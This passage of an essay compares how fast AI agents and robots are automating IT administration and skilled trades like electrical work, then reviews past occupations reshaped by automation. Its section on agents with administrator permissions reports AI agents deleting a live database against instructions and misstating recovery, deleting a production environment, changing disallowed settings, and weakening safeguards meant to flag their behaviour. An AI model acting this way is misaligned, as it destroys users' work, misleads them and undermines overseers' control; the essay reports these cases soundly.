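| Security | Block known threats | Search for weaknesses and draft new rules | Accepting a risk on the company's behalf |
| Replacing hardware | Move work to another machine | Identify the failing part and order a new one | Fitting it |
| Helping users | Let people reset their own passwords | Answer common questions and change settings | People who can't describe the problem or can't get online |
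| Approving changes | Reject changes that fail a test | Summarise the change and its risks | Saying yes, and answering for the result |

Published results cover monitoring and fault diagnosis much better than the other eight tasks. For those eight, the third column describes what current agents can do if a company gives them access, but good figures on how often they get it right are hard to find. Managing access is a partial exception, because three Incident-Arena tasks combined a fault in database permissions with a second fault, and the agents passed between 33 and 49 percent of the time. Routine access requests are easier than those tasks, though mistakes in them can go unnoticed.

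Fitting a part is the only work in the table that software can't do at all. It is also the task most like an electrician's. Administrators do less of it than they used to, even without robots, because companies moved their servers into large data centres, where the provider's technicians can replace disks for thousands of customers.

Approving an AI's work may take up very little of the working day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline (a chain of programs that pass data along), repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy it. Claude did most of the work that used to fill the hours before that decision.

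### Longer assignments

Incident-Arena gives an agent an hour and SRE-Marathon runs for about 90 minutes, but much of an administrator's work takes longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's own researchers without human help. The share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better choices by researchers could explain some of the improvement.

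Two kinds of task in these figures resemble IT administration. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computing jobs that produce a new model, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Watching a training run for problems is quite similar to watching a server. Serving code has to stay fast and reliable under heavy traffic, which may be why agents fail at it more often. An employer who knew only the average success rate would trust agents too little with monitoring and far too much with serving code.

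OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' judgment, but they don't want to work without them. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, and agreeing to it in a survey is easier than actually giving up colleagues.

Progress has been even faster on freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for Opus 5.5. But a freelance project usually ends when the client accepts a file, while a network has to keep running after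 the administrator changes it.

Agents have also completed some very large programming jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved Bun from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code, so the work averaged nearly 50,000 lines a day. Nobody can read code that fast, so an engineer in this position has to rely on tests. Rewrites suit AI unusually well because the old program already does what the new one should do, and anyone can compare the two.

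Rewrites like this threaten a part of IT administration that looked fairly safe, which is maintaining the fifteen-year-old system that only one person understands. If a company can replace such a system in weeks, it has less reason to keep the system or the person. The comparison is imperfect because many old systems lack good tests and nobody remembers why they work as they do.

The newest models still fall short of a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its own staff.

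### Agents with an administrator's permissions

An AI agent can repair a server only if it has permission to change it, and the same permission often lets the agent do damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database although he had told it not to change anything, then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable, and the company began to automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones, a precaution administrators were taking long before AI agents existed.

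In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down in part of China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed human error rather than AI, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

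Amazon's explanation is partly fair, because Kiro could delete only what someone had allowed it to. But companies give experienced staff broad permissions because they trust those people to leave most of the permissions unused, and they don't yet have the same reason to trust an agent. When an agent makes a mistake, customers still hold the company responsible, and the company looks for the person who granted the access.

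Instructions alone don't keep agents within their limits. In 15 percent of the Incident-Arena attempts, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't allow it to change, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. Fu and colleagues also cite a study in which coding agents given vague instructions for operations work overstepped their limits in 56 to 68 percent of runs. The systems that monitor agents may also need protection from them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

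A company therefore needs technical limits that an agent can't change. Setting these limits is one of the new tasks AI creates for administrators, but it may not employ many people, because one administrator can write the rules for hundreds of identical agents.

### How fast the remainder is shrinking

For now, much more than 5 to 10 percent of this kind of work needs a human. Even the best agent failed more than a third of the time on Incident-Arena, and agents at OpenAI needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

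However, the remainder isn't fixed. The failure rate on those OpenAI tasks fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months. If it kept falling by the same proportion every seven months, it would reach 10 percent around the middle of 2029 and 5 percent in the autumn of 2030. Two measurements are too few for a forecast, especially if researchers were also getting better at choosing tasks. Still, there is no sign in these figures that progress will stop at 90 or 95 percent.

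Anthropic's figures have risen faster. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind this number, which is a reason for caution.

Some of the failures also look fixable without a better model. If every Incident-Arena attempt that included the full repair had passed, the overall pass rate would have been about 58 percent instead of 35. A separate program could monitor the service for a few minutes before accepting the agent's report, and send the agent back to work if errors continued. It would miss some problems, such as a setting that the agent should not have changed, but permissions can block some of those changes.

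The tests may understate what AI can do, because Fu and colleagues looked for tasks that would expose the weaknesses of leading models. Agents would presumably do better on everyday faults. But the tests are too easy in other ways. Someone has already written down what the agent should achieve and measured what a healthy system looks like. Each problem also lasts only an hour or two, so a security rule that would cause trouble a year later doesn't affect the score.

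The repair tests also leave out much of the job. They cover none of the six tasks on O*NET OnLine's list of 20 that mostly involve people or physical objects: discussing problems with users, training them, finding out what they need, dealing with vendors, loading tapes and paper, and keeping spare parts. AI can still do some of this work. A chatbot can teach a new employee to use the finance system, and ordinary software can reorder parts. AI is less likely to find out that the sales team keeps its customer records in a spreadsheet on one laptop, which usually comes up only when someone stops by to fix something else.

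## How far the skilled trades resist automation

Robots can't yet rewire a house, or even connect the cables in a desktop computer. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a paper for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the best robot results. One of their test tasks was to connect three kinds of cable inside a standard computer case, with the other parts already in place, so that the computer starts. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted the whole task. Wiring an old house is harder in nearly every respect, since a computer case is open on one side and well lit, and its sockets are in much the same places as in any other case.

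### Rewiring an old house

Suppose an electrician has to replace the wiring in a house from the 1920s while the owners live there. He first looks around the loft, opens sockets and works out which cable feeds which room. Robots are fairly good at moving around and looking. The Elios 3, a $29,000 drone that can survive collisions, inspects boilers and mine shafts by itself. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. A drone might find the old cables in the loft, but it couldn't take a socket off the wall.

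The electrician then has to reach the cables. He lifts floorboards, cuts into plaster, and drills through a joist while lying on his side under the roof. A robot would have to fit into the same gap with its tools, brace itself against the drill, and avoid putting a foot through the ceiling below. The best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, and they often couldn't recharge from the house because its power is off for much of the job.

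An electrician feeding new cable through a wall cavity can't see the end of it, but he can feel whether it has snagged. Touch may matter less than roboticists used to think. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has trained a robot to put a key in a lock and turn it, guided only by cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who set this task as part of a challenge admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do without sensing force. But the robot took about five times as long as a person, and across the challenge the company's robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time. The lock was also in plain view, and an ordinary camera can't show why a cable has stuck behind plaster.

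A wall may contain things that no plan shows, such as a plastered-over joint or a beam in the cable's path. The electrician picks another route and tells the owners what it will cost. A robot may never have encountered anything similar in training. Rivière and Denain consider such unfamiliar situations the main obstacle to wider use of robots, because most demonstrations show a robot tuned for one task in one place.

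Every house is different, and robots have made some progress in handling that variety, at least in easier work. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and robots using it could then tidy bedrooms and make beds in homes that weren't in the training data, though often not at the first attempt. A robot can safely retry picking up a sock, but a failed attempt at drilling through a wall could puncture a water pipe behind it.

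Connecting the cables also takes very high reliability. Suppose the house needs 200 connections and a robot gets each one right 99.4 percent of the time, which would match the best cable work described below. The chance that all 200 are right is

$$0.994^{200} \approx 0.30$$

Tests would catch most of the bad electrical connections a machine made, as they do when a person makes them, but a loose connection can pass a test and overheat years later.

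Someone has to be liable for that risk. Where the law requires a licensed electrician, the robot's owner would need one to supervise it, and an insurer would want to know who pays if the house burns down. This protects the supervising electrician more than the trade as a whole, because if the law lets one electrician take responsibility for five robots, the electricians they replace are not protected.

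Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people. A robot five times slower than the electrician would need 200 hours for his 40-hour job. If it worked 20 hours a day, it would finish in ten days, compared with his five. Those hours might be acceptable in an empty house, but not where a family is trying to sleep.

### The best results come from factories

Some robots already handle cables well. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report putting a two-armed robot on a working production line for electric motors in Pohang, South Korea. It picked up each motor, pushed three flexible cables into holes with less than a millimetre to spare, and soldered them. The robot learned each difficult step from less than 20 minutes of data, whereas conventional robots replay fixed movements and can't handle cables that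 bend differently each time.

The robot finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, and 322 of its 324 cable connections succeeded. It needed 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Pauses while people reached into its workspace raised its average to about 172 seconds, or roughly 21 motors an hour. A worker who takes the ten-minute break that Korean law requires every hour would make about the same number.

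People still loaded the parts and removed the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. Soldering had taken about half of one operator's working cycle, time the operator could now use to run another machine and test the motors. Kim and colleagues all work for Neuromeka, whose factory they used, and the trial lasted less than one shift. Even so, it's better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the motors had to pass the factory's normal quality checks.

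*Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports a weaker result for similar work. A harness is a set of cables with the connectors already attached. The machine assembled 67 out of 80 correctly, taking about 15 seconds each at its fastest setting. Insertion worked 49 times out of 50 once the cable was lined up, so most failures came from positioning the floppy cable.

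The table adds results from Rivière and Denain's review. CATL is a Chinese battery maker, and its figures are its own claims.

| Task | Setting | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items | Working warehouses | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Inserting and soldering motor cables | Production line | 99.4% | 13% longer per motor than experienced workers |
| Folding napkins | One 24-hour run | 99.4% | 60% of human speed |
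| Plugging connectors into battery packs | CATL's factory | 99% | Human speed |
| Sorting packages | One-hour demonstration | Over 95% | A quarter of human speed |
| Assembling cable harnesses | Repeated trials | 84% | 15 seconds each at best |
| Physical Intelligence's challenge tasks | Demonstrations | About 52% | A fifth of human speed with the key |

Robots do worst in homes. Stanford's AI Index found that they fail about 88 percent of household tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). That average depends heavily on which tasks are included. For example, Physical Intelligence reports 95 percent success at folding T-shirts and 75 percent for harder items such as jeans.

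### Robots on building sites

Building sites are less predictable than factories, and the robots that work there mostly do one step of a job, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. Thibault (2026) reports in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines that repeat one task have had the most success. Investors now expect more, and in August 2026 SoftBank backed the construction robot company Gravis Robotics in a $200 million funding round. Contractors' use of robots on site more than doubled in 2026, according to the research firm BuiltWorlds, as cited in the trade magazine Contractor (2026). But a contractor who buys a surveying robot still needs as many electricians as before.

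*Sample-Efficient Robot Skill Learning for Construction Tasks* (2025) illustrates how much a robot's surroundings matter. Researchers trained a robot to pick up a building panel and install it. With little training, it picked up the panel in 100 percent of attempts in one test scene and 60 percent in the other.

Humanoid robots could in principle use a tradesman's ladders and tools. Quirke's *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (2026) reports that Shimizu, one of Japan's largest contractors, began testing them on building sites because it can't find enough workers. Humanoids already in paid use do simpler work. New Market Pitch, which sells market research, reports in its *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker* (2026) that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract.

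### When a robot might wire a house

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that, by about 2040, AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home, given the same information as a human electrician.

Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get it done within a year of deciding to try, so that estimate is not a forecast of when electricians will lose their jobs. The question was also about a new home, where the electrician can usually work while the walls are still open. An old house would presumably take longer.

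The same researchers gave even odds that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. So the researchers were much too cautious about mathematics, and they may have been too cautious about wiring as well. But they also got the order wrong, as Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect. They thought AI would do the wiring about ten years before the mathematics, and the mathematics came first. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named a computer or mathematical job.

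Better language models may help robots somewhat. Anthropic tested them as supervisors of a separate model that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. Newer language models are better at recognising when a movement is about to fail, and the strongest helped with tasks that the arm's own model couldn't do alone. On average, though, the arm did slightly better without a supervisor.

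Even a capable robot would take time to spread. One precision component limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, or 30 times current output, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. If output doubled every 10 to 16 months, Epoch AI's estimate for mature types of robot, it would reach that limit in about four to six and a half years. Factories and warehouses would compete for the same robots and are easier places for them to work.

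Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus don't expect construction jobs to collapse soon. In early December 2026, the median forecasts in the site's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* were that the number of American construction workers would fall by 0.7 percent between 2025 and 2035, labourers and movers by 6.5 percent, and software developers by 10.4 percent. This order fits the claim that computer work is automated first, but the uncertainty is much larger than the differences. The middle half of the forecast for construction runs from a 16 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. Metaculus' *Construction Workers* quotes one of the site's professional forecasters, Nathan Metzger, who thinks there is a good chance that robots will be able to do all of these jobs by 2035.

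### Truck drivers and warehouse workers

Imas thinks people should worry more about trucking and warehousing, because employers gain most from automating jobs with few tasks. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and on long-haul routes other people usually plan the trip and load the truck.

Driverless trucks already carry goods commercially, but only on limited routes. Imas says Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics run large pilots and commercial services. The technology is more mature in remote mines. Rivière and Denain report that thousands of self-driving haul trucks work there around the clock with little supervision. A mine's owner can keep everyone else off the road, which a haulage company can't do on a public motorway.

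Forecasts for automating trucking have also slipped before. AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected it to become fully automatable later than respondents to a similar 2016 survey did. Besides driving, drivers notice shifting loads, deal with burst tyres and find the right gate at a customer's yard. But an employer could give those tasks to a roadside crew and to staff at each depot, so people could keep doing them even if few drivers were still employed.

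The evidence for Imas's view is stronger in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, handles items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and signals for help when it can't manage one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is over 99 percent and possibly 99.9 percent.

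These warehouses also still need people, but for very little of the work. Suppose a warehouse moves 100,000 items a day and a person needs a minute for each item the robots can't handle. If the robots are 99 percent reliable, people handle 1,000 items a day, which takes about two eight-hour shifts. At 99.9 percent, people handle 100 items, which takes less than two hours.

Truck drivers and warehouse pickers aren't in the skilled trades, so even if they lose their jobs first, IT administration could still be automated before plumbing. But the same reasoning applies to many factory welders, and perhaps to an electrician who fits the same sockets in 200 identical flats.

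### How the trades could change without a robot electrician

One way to automate a trade is to move its work into a factory. A builder can order wall panels or whole bathrooms with the cables already inside, so the electrician on site only has to join them. As an invented example, suppose wiring a flat takes 100 hours on site, and prefabrication replaces this with 30 hours on site and 20 in a factory. Electrical work falls by half without any robots, and the 20 factory hours are in a setting that suits robots. Car makers already assemble wiring harnesses before fitting them in cars.

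*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) tested a robot on a job of this kind. The robot had to pick up a building component by suction, insert it and press it into place. It succeeded in all 100 test runs when experienced installers had corrected it during training, but in only about 76 when it was trained without their corrections. This doesn't help with the 1920s house, though, because its walls can't be moved to a factory.

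AI could also guide people with less training. A homeowner can photograph a dead socket and ask a chatbot what to check. Rivière, who also forecasts for Metaculus, expects chatbots to take some repairs away from electricians and plumbers, but thinks the effect will stay marginal compared with that of robots. Employers might make more use of AI guidance. If assistants with headsets can follow instructions from an AI system, one qualified electrician could oversee several of them and do only the difficult or legally restricted work himself. The trade would still need people to do the manual work, but fewer with four years of training, and the assistants would earn less. A bad instruction about a live cable can kill someone, so licensing authorities have good reason to be slow to allow this.

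The last route is competition from people who leave office work. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes workers leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades. In a survey by the payroll company ADP, quoted in AFP's *Job Forever* (2026), only 22 percent of 27- to 39-year-olds who use AI several times a week think their jobs are safe. If many of them become electricians, electricians' wages could fall even though no machine can do the work.

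How far wages fall depends on demand. As a rough guide, if the number of electricians changes by a factor $S$ and demand for their work by a factor $D$, their wage changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{D}{S}\right)^{1/e}$$

where $e$ is the elasticity of demand for their labour. Suppose $e$ is 0.5 and the number of electricians grows by 10 percent. With no change in demand, the wage falls by about 17 percent. If demand grows by 15 percent over the same period, the wage rises by about 9 percent.

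### More work and more apprentices

Demand for skilled tradespeople currently seems to outweigh the effects of automation, partly because AI needs data centres, which require a great deal of wiring. The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, surveyed 1,830 respondents in the summer of 2026, and 28 percent had worked on a data centre in the past year (Green, 2026, *The profession AI is hitting the hardest*). Of those, 58 percent said such projects had increased competition for skilled workers, and 49 percent reported more pressure on wages. Electricians were the hardest construction workers to hire.

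More than eight in ten firms had raised base pay by at least as much as the year before, but many jobs stayed open. Macrina Wilkins of the association said that higher pay mostly moves the same electricians from one employer to another, and that without enough of them "you are just going to have to wait". Contractors have an interest in publicising a shortage because it supports their case for more training and more foreign workers, but they would hardly keep raising pay if electricians were easy to find.

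The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Trade schools see enrollment bumps as students worry about AI* (2026) links rising trade school enrolment to students' worries about AI, and Hsu (2026), in *She went to college to become a social worker*, found college graduates among the new apprentices. Metaculus forecasters expect American community colleges and trade schools to award 9.6 percent more degrees in 2034–35 than ten years earlier, and the number of bachelor's degrees to fall by 2.7 percent.

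An electrical apprenticeship takes several years, so today's shortage won't end quickly, and retirements will make it worse. Someone who starts now risks qualifying alongside a large group of other apprentices just as the building boom slows. A finished data centre needs far fewer electricians than one under construction. High wages in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about wages in 2036, even if robots make no progress.

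### Predictable work and varied work

Predictability matters most in determining whether a robot can do the work. The motor factory's robot and the electrician in the old house both have to get flexible cable into a tight space, but the robot works with the same three holes in good light 108 times in a row. Warehouse robots succeed for much the same reason, since their owners can arrange the building around them. The manual workers most at risk are therefore those who do similar things in the same place every day, whether or not they needed long training.

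The difference between desk and manual work matters more when the work is varied. On Incident-Arena, the best AI agent repaired almost two thirds of a set of very different server faults. No robot has achieved a comparable result with faults in buildings. Software has become fairly good at solving unfamiliar problems on a screen, while a robot may fail because someone has moved the panel it was supposed to pick up.

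IT administrators are therefore likely to lose more of their work, and sooner, than electricians who repair old houses. But a welder at a factory bench may well lose his job before the person who runs the factory's network. The order could change if robots trained in many houses start to work reliably in houses they have never seen. Robots tidying bedrooms are the first sign of this, and their progress matters to anyone choosing a trade in the expectation that differences between buildings will protect it from automation.

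## What happened to occupations whose tasks were mostly automated

Since 1950, machines have taken over much of the work in many occupations but have almost never eliminated one. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census (usually reported in the news as 270) to 2010. He could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation.

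Even elevator operators kept their jobs for decades after a machine could replace them. The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took about fifty years to feel comfortable riding in one, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*.

Bessen's count supports the claim that occupations rarely lose their last human task, but it is weak evidence that the jobs will last, because it leaves out occupations that disappeared for reasons other than automation. Boarding-house keepers ran out of customers, and telegraph operators lost their work when the telegraph became obsolete. Fox News reports that 32 occupations were lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence. Together with elevator operators, these make up about one in seven of the occupations listed in 1950.

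The count also includes as survivors occupations in which very few people still work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* lists 3,500 telephone operators and 13,900 knitting and weaving machine operators in 2025, out of about 170 million American jobs. Both occupations still exist, but a school leaver could not rely on either for a career.

Bessen used the count to make the narrower point that automating most of an occupation differs economically from automating all of it. During the nineteenth century, machines replaced 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but demand for cloth grew so fast that the number of weavers rose. An occupation can therefore grow with only 2 percent of that labour left to people, as long as demand grows fast enough. If machines had done the last 2 percent too, no increase in demand would have kept weavers employed.

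He also checked the 37 occupations that Frey and Osborne had judged fully automatable in 2013, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. By 2016, none had been completely automated. But three years is a short time, and an occupation can lose most of its jobs without being completely automated.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. An operator connected each call by plugging a cable into a switchboard. Each new subscriber could call all the others, so the work grew faster than the number of subscribers. With dial service, callers dialed the number themselves and equipment at the exchange made the connection.

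Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, the dominant telephone company, did not start replacing its operators until the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that nearly every other part of the business depended on how operators switched calls. The company therefore had to change much more than the switchboards. The operators' work was expensive to separate from the rest of the firm, which protected their jobs for a long time but not permanently.

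Telephone operators' jobs disappeared quickly once a city switched to dial service. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the switch in American cities. It concentrates on about 2,800 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Similar cities often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing city ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. Comparing such cities allowed the two economists to separate the effect of dial service from the effects of other changes in those years.

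The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after the switch to automation. That removed almost 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired. Because turnover was high, the change may have eliminated a potential first job for 10 to 15 percent of some age groups.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next to find out what happened to the operators themselves. Many had changed their names when they married, so the economists traced them through family trees that members of the public had compiled. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without dial service.

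Ten years later, women whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, a drop of about a third. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less. These averages understate the harm to the women who wanted to stay, because many operators would have left within ten years anyway.

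A government report from 1933 covers 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time, and many who found work earned less than before.

Younger women did much better. In cities that switched to dial service, later groups of young women were as likely to have jobs as they would have been without the switch. More of them became secretaries, typists or waitresses, and much of the secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell much, though wage data from the period are limited. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand for workers.

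Some of the jobs these women moved into have since been largely automated too. The US had only 40,400 word processors and typists in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to fall by another 34 percent by 2035, the steepest decline on its list. But typing provided work for decades, long enough to cover the working lives of most of the women who took it up in the 1930s.

### Bank tellers

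Cash machines took over a central part of a bank teller's job, but according to Bessen, the number of full-time-equivalent tellers rose by 2 percent a year from 2000, when the machines were spreading widely. He attributes this to branches becoming cheaper to run, which led banks to open many more of them. He thought the case might be typical of automation.

However, the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, and the number of job advertisements by almost two thirds. On those figures, the decline was under way before Bessen published his paper. Bessen converted survey answers about hours into full-time jobs, so his figures don't match these exactly.

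The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* attributes the decline partly to online banking. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but customers who can deposit a cheque by photographing it have little reason to visit one. Newer machines also do more of tellers' remaining work, such as issuing debit cards, and video kiosks let one teller serve customers in several places. There were about 339,200 tellers in 2025, and the bureau expects 294,500 in 2035.

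This decline is more gradual than the change operators in Lawrence faced in 1924, and slow enough for banks to manage largely without dismissing people. The projected loss is about 4,500 jobs a year, while the bureau expects banks to fill about 26,800 teller positions a year as people retire or move to other work.

### Travel agents

Most travel agent jobs disappeared, but average pay at travel agencies went up. An analysis by Stripe economist Ernie Tedeschi, cited in Silicon Continent, found that the number of travel agents is more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. Over the same period, average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average. Travellers began to search for flights and book rooms themselves, while the remaining agents moved towards expensive, personalised trips and charged fees for planning them.

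The size of the fall depends on whom you count. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an article from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, puts travel agency payrolls at about half their level at the turn of the century. Those payrolls include people who aren't agents, which may explain the difference.

Agents' average pay can rise when lower-paid agents leave, even if nobody who stays gets a raise. Suppose an agency has six booking clerks who earn $800 a week and four trip planners who earn $1,000, for an average of $880. If the six clerks leave, the average rises to $1,000, though the planners earn the same as before. Some agents probably do earn more, since they now charge for advice that used to be free, but the figures don't show how many.

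Higher pay also made up for only a small part of the lost work. If employment falls to 40 percent of its peak and relative pay rises from 87 to 99, the occupation's total pay, measured against average earnings, is

$$0.40 \times \frac{99}{87} \approx 0.46$$

of what it was. So even if every remaining agent earned the agency average, the occupation as a whole would have lost more than half of its earnings.

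a16z argues that the agents who left found work elsewhere, because the share of Americans with jobs is about the same as in 2000 once you adjust for ageing. That share can stay the same while former agents retire early or take worse jobs and other people fill new positions. The study of telephone operators followed the same women over time, and it found that many of those already in the job did lose out.

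The number of remaining travel agents seems stable for now. *Where are the AI job losses* (Slok, 2026) reports that employment at travel agencies has stayed at about 75,000 since early 2023, although customers increasingly use AI agents to search for and book trips. In *Travel Agents*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the number of agents at 61,500 in 2025 and projects almost exactly as many in 2035. Their median pay of $50,160 is close to the $50,980 for all occupations.

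### Whether machines take the simple or the expert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer an explanation for why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. They compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who keep track of what is in a warehouse. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it, but the results were almost opposite:

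| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Change | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation.

Automation mostly took over the simple tasks of accounting clerks, such as recording transactions. The remaining work was solving problems that take training, such as finding out why two sets of records disagree. Inventory clerks lost tasks that had required some expertise, such as calculating prices and checking stock against specifications. They were left with counting boxes and putting them on shelves, which almost anyone can learn to do.

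The model behind this comparison ranks tasks from least to most expert. Workers can do tasks only up to their own level, and everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines don't. If automation removes expert tasks, more people qualify for the job, so wages fall and employment rises. If it removes simple tasks, the average remaining task is harder, fewer people qualify, and wages rise while employment falls.

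Suppose we rate three of an IT administrator's tasks on an invented scale of expertise, with password resets at 1, routine access requests at 3 and fault diagnosis at 8. The average is 4. If AI automates the resets and access requests, the average rises to 8. If it automates diagnosis instead, the average falls to 2, and her employer can replace her with someone cheaper.

To test the idea, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to measure expertise in thousands of tasks without judging each one by hand. A task counts as more expert if its description contains words that are rare in ordinary writing and belong to a recognisable field, such as engineering or masonry. They took word frequencies from a guide that educators use. Occupations with higher scores tend to pay more, which suggests the measure is useful even if it sounds crude.

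They then compared job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. The two sets came from different government databases, which often describe the same task in different words, so the economists used software that converts each description into numbers representing its meaning. They treated 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as new. They compared these changes with wages and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

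The results fit the model. Pay fell, relative to other occupations, where expert tasks had disappeared or simple ones had been added, and it rose where the opposite had happened. Employment moved in the opposite direction from pay. Separately, occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them.

The model assumes that customers buy a good deal more of a service when it gets cheaper. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerk jobs could plausibly have declined instead because companies already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. If so, the job losses had little to do with a shortage of qualified people. This matters for IT administration, which is also an overhead cost.

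Accountants give some support to the idea that expertise protects jobs. They work with the same financial records as the clerks but interpret tax law and advise clients. American companies listed on the stock exchange also need a licensed accountant to sign documents they file with the regulator. Accountants' median pay in 2024 was $81,680, compared with $49,210 for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*. The bureau expects AI to automate some of accountants' routine work without reducing overall demand for them. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that the number of clerks will fall by 5.6 percent between 2025 and 2035.

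### Radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand, and anyone who followed his advice needlessly gave up a well-paid career. His prediction about radiologists is a reason for caution about how soon his more recent warnings about office work will come true.

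His prediction was about reading images, but a radiologist does more than that. Silicon Continent points out that a radiologist who has spoken to the patient and studied the medical record reads a scan better than one who sees only the image. A radiologist also signs the diagnosis and is legally responsible for it.

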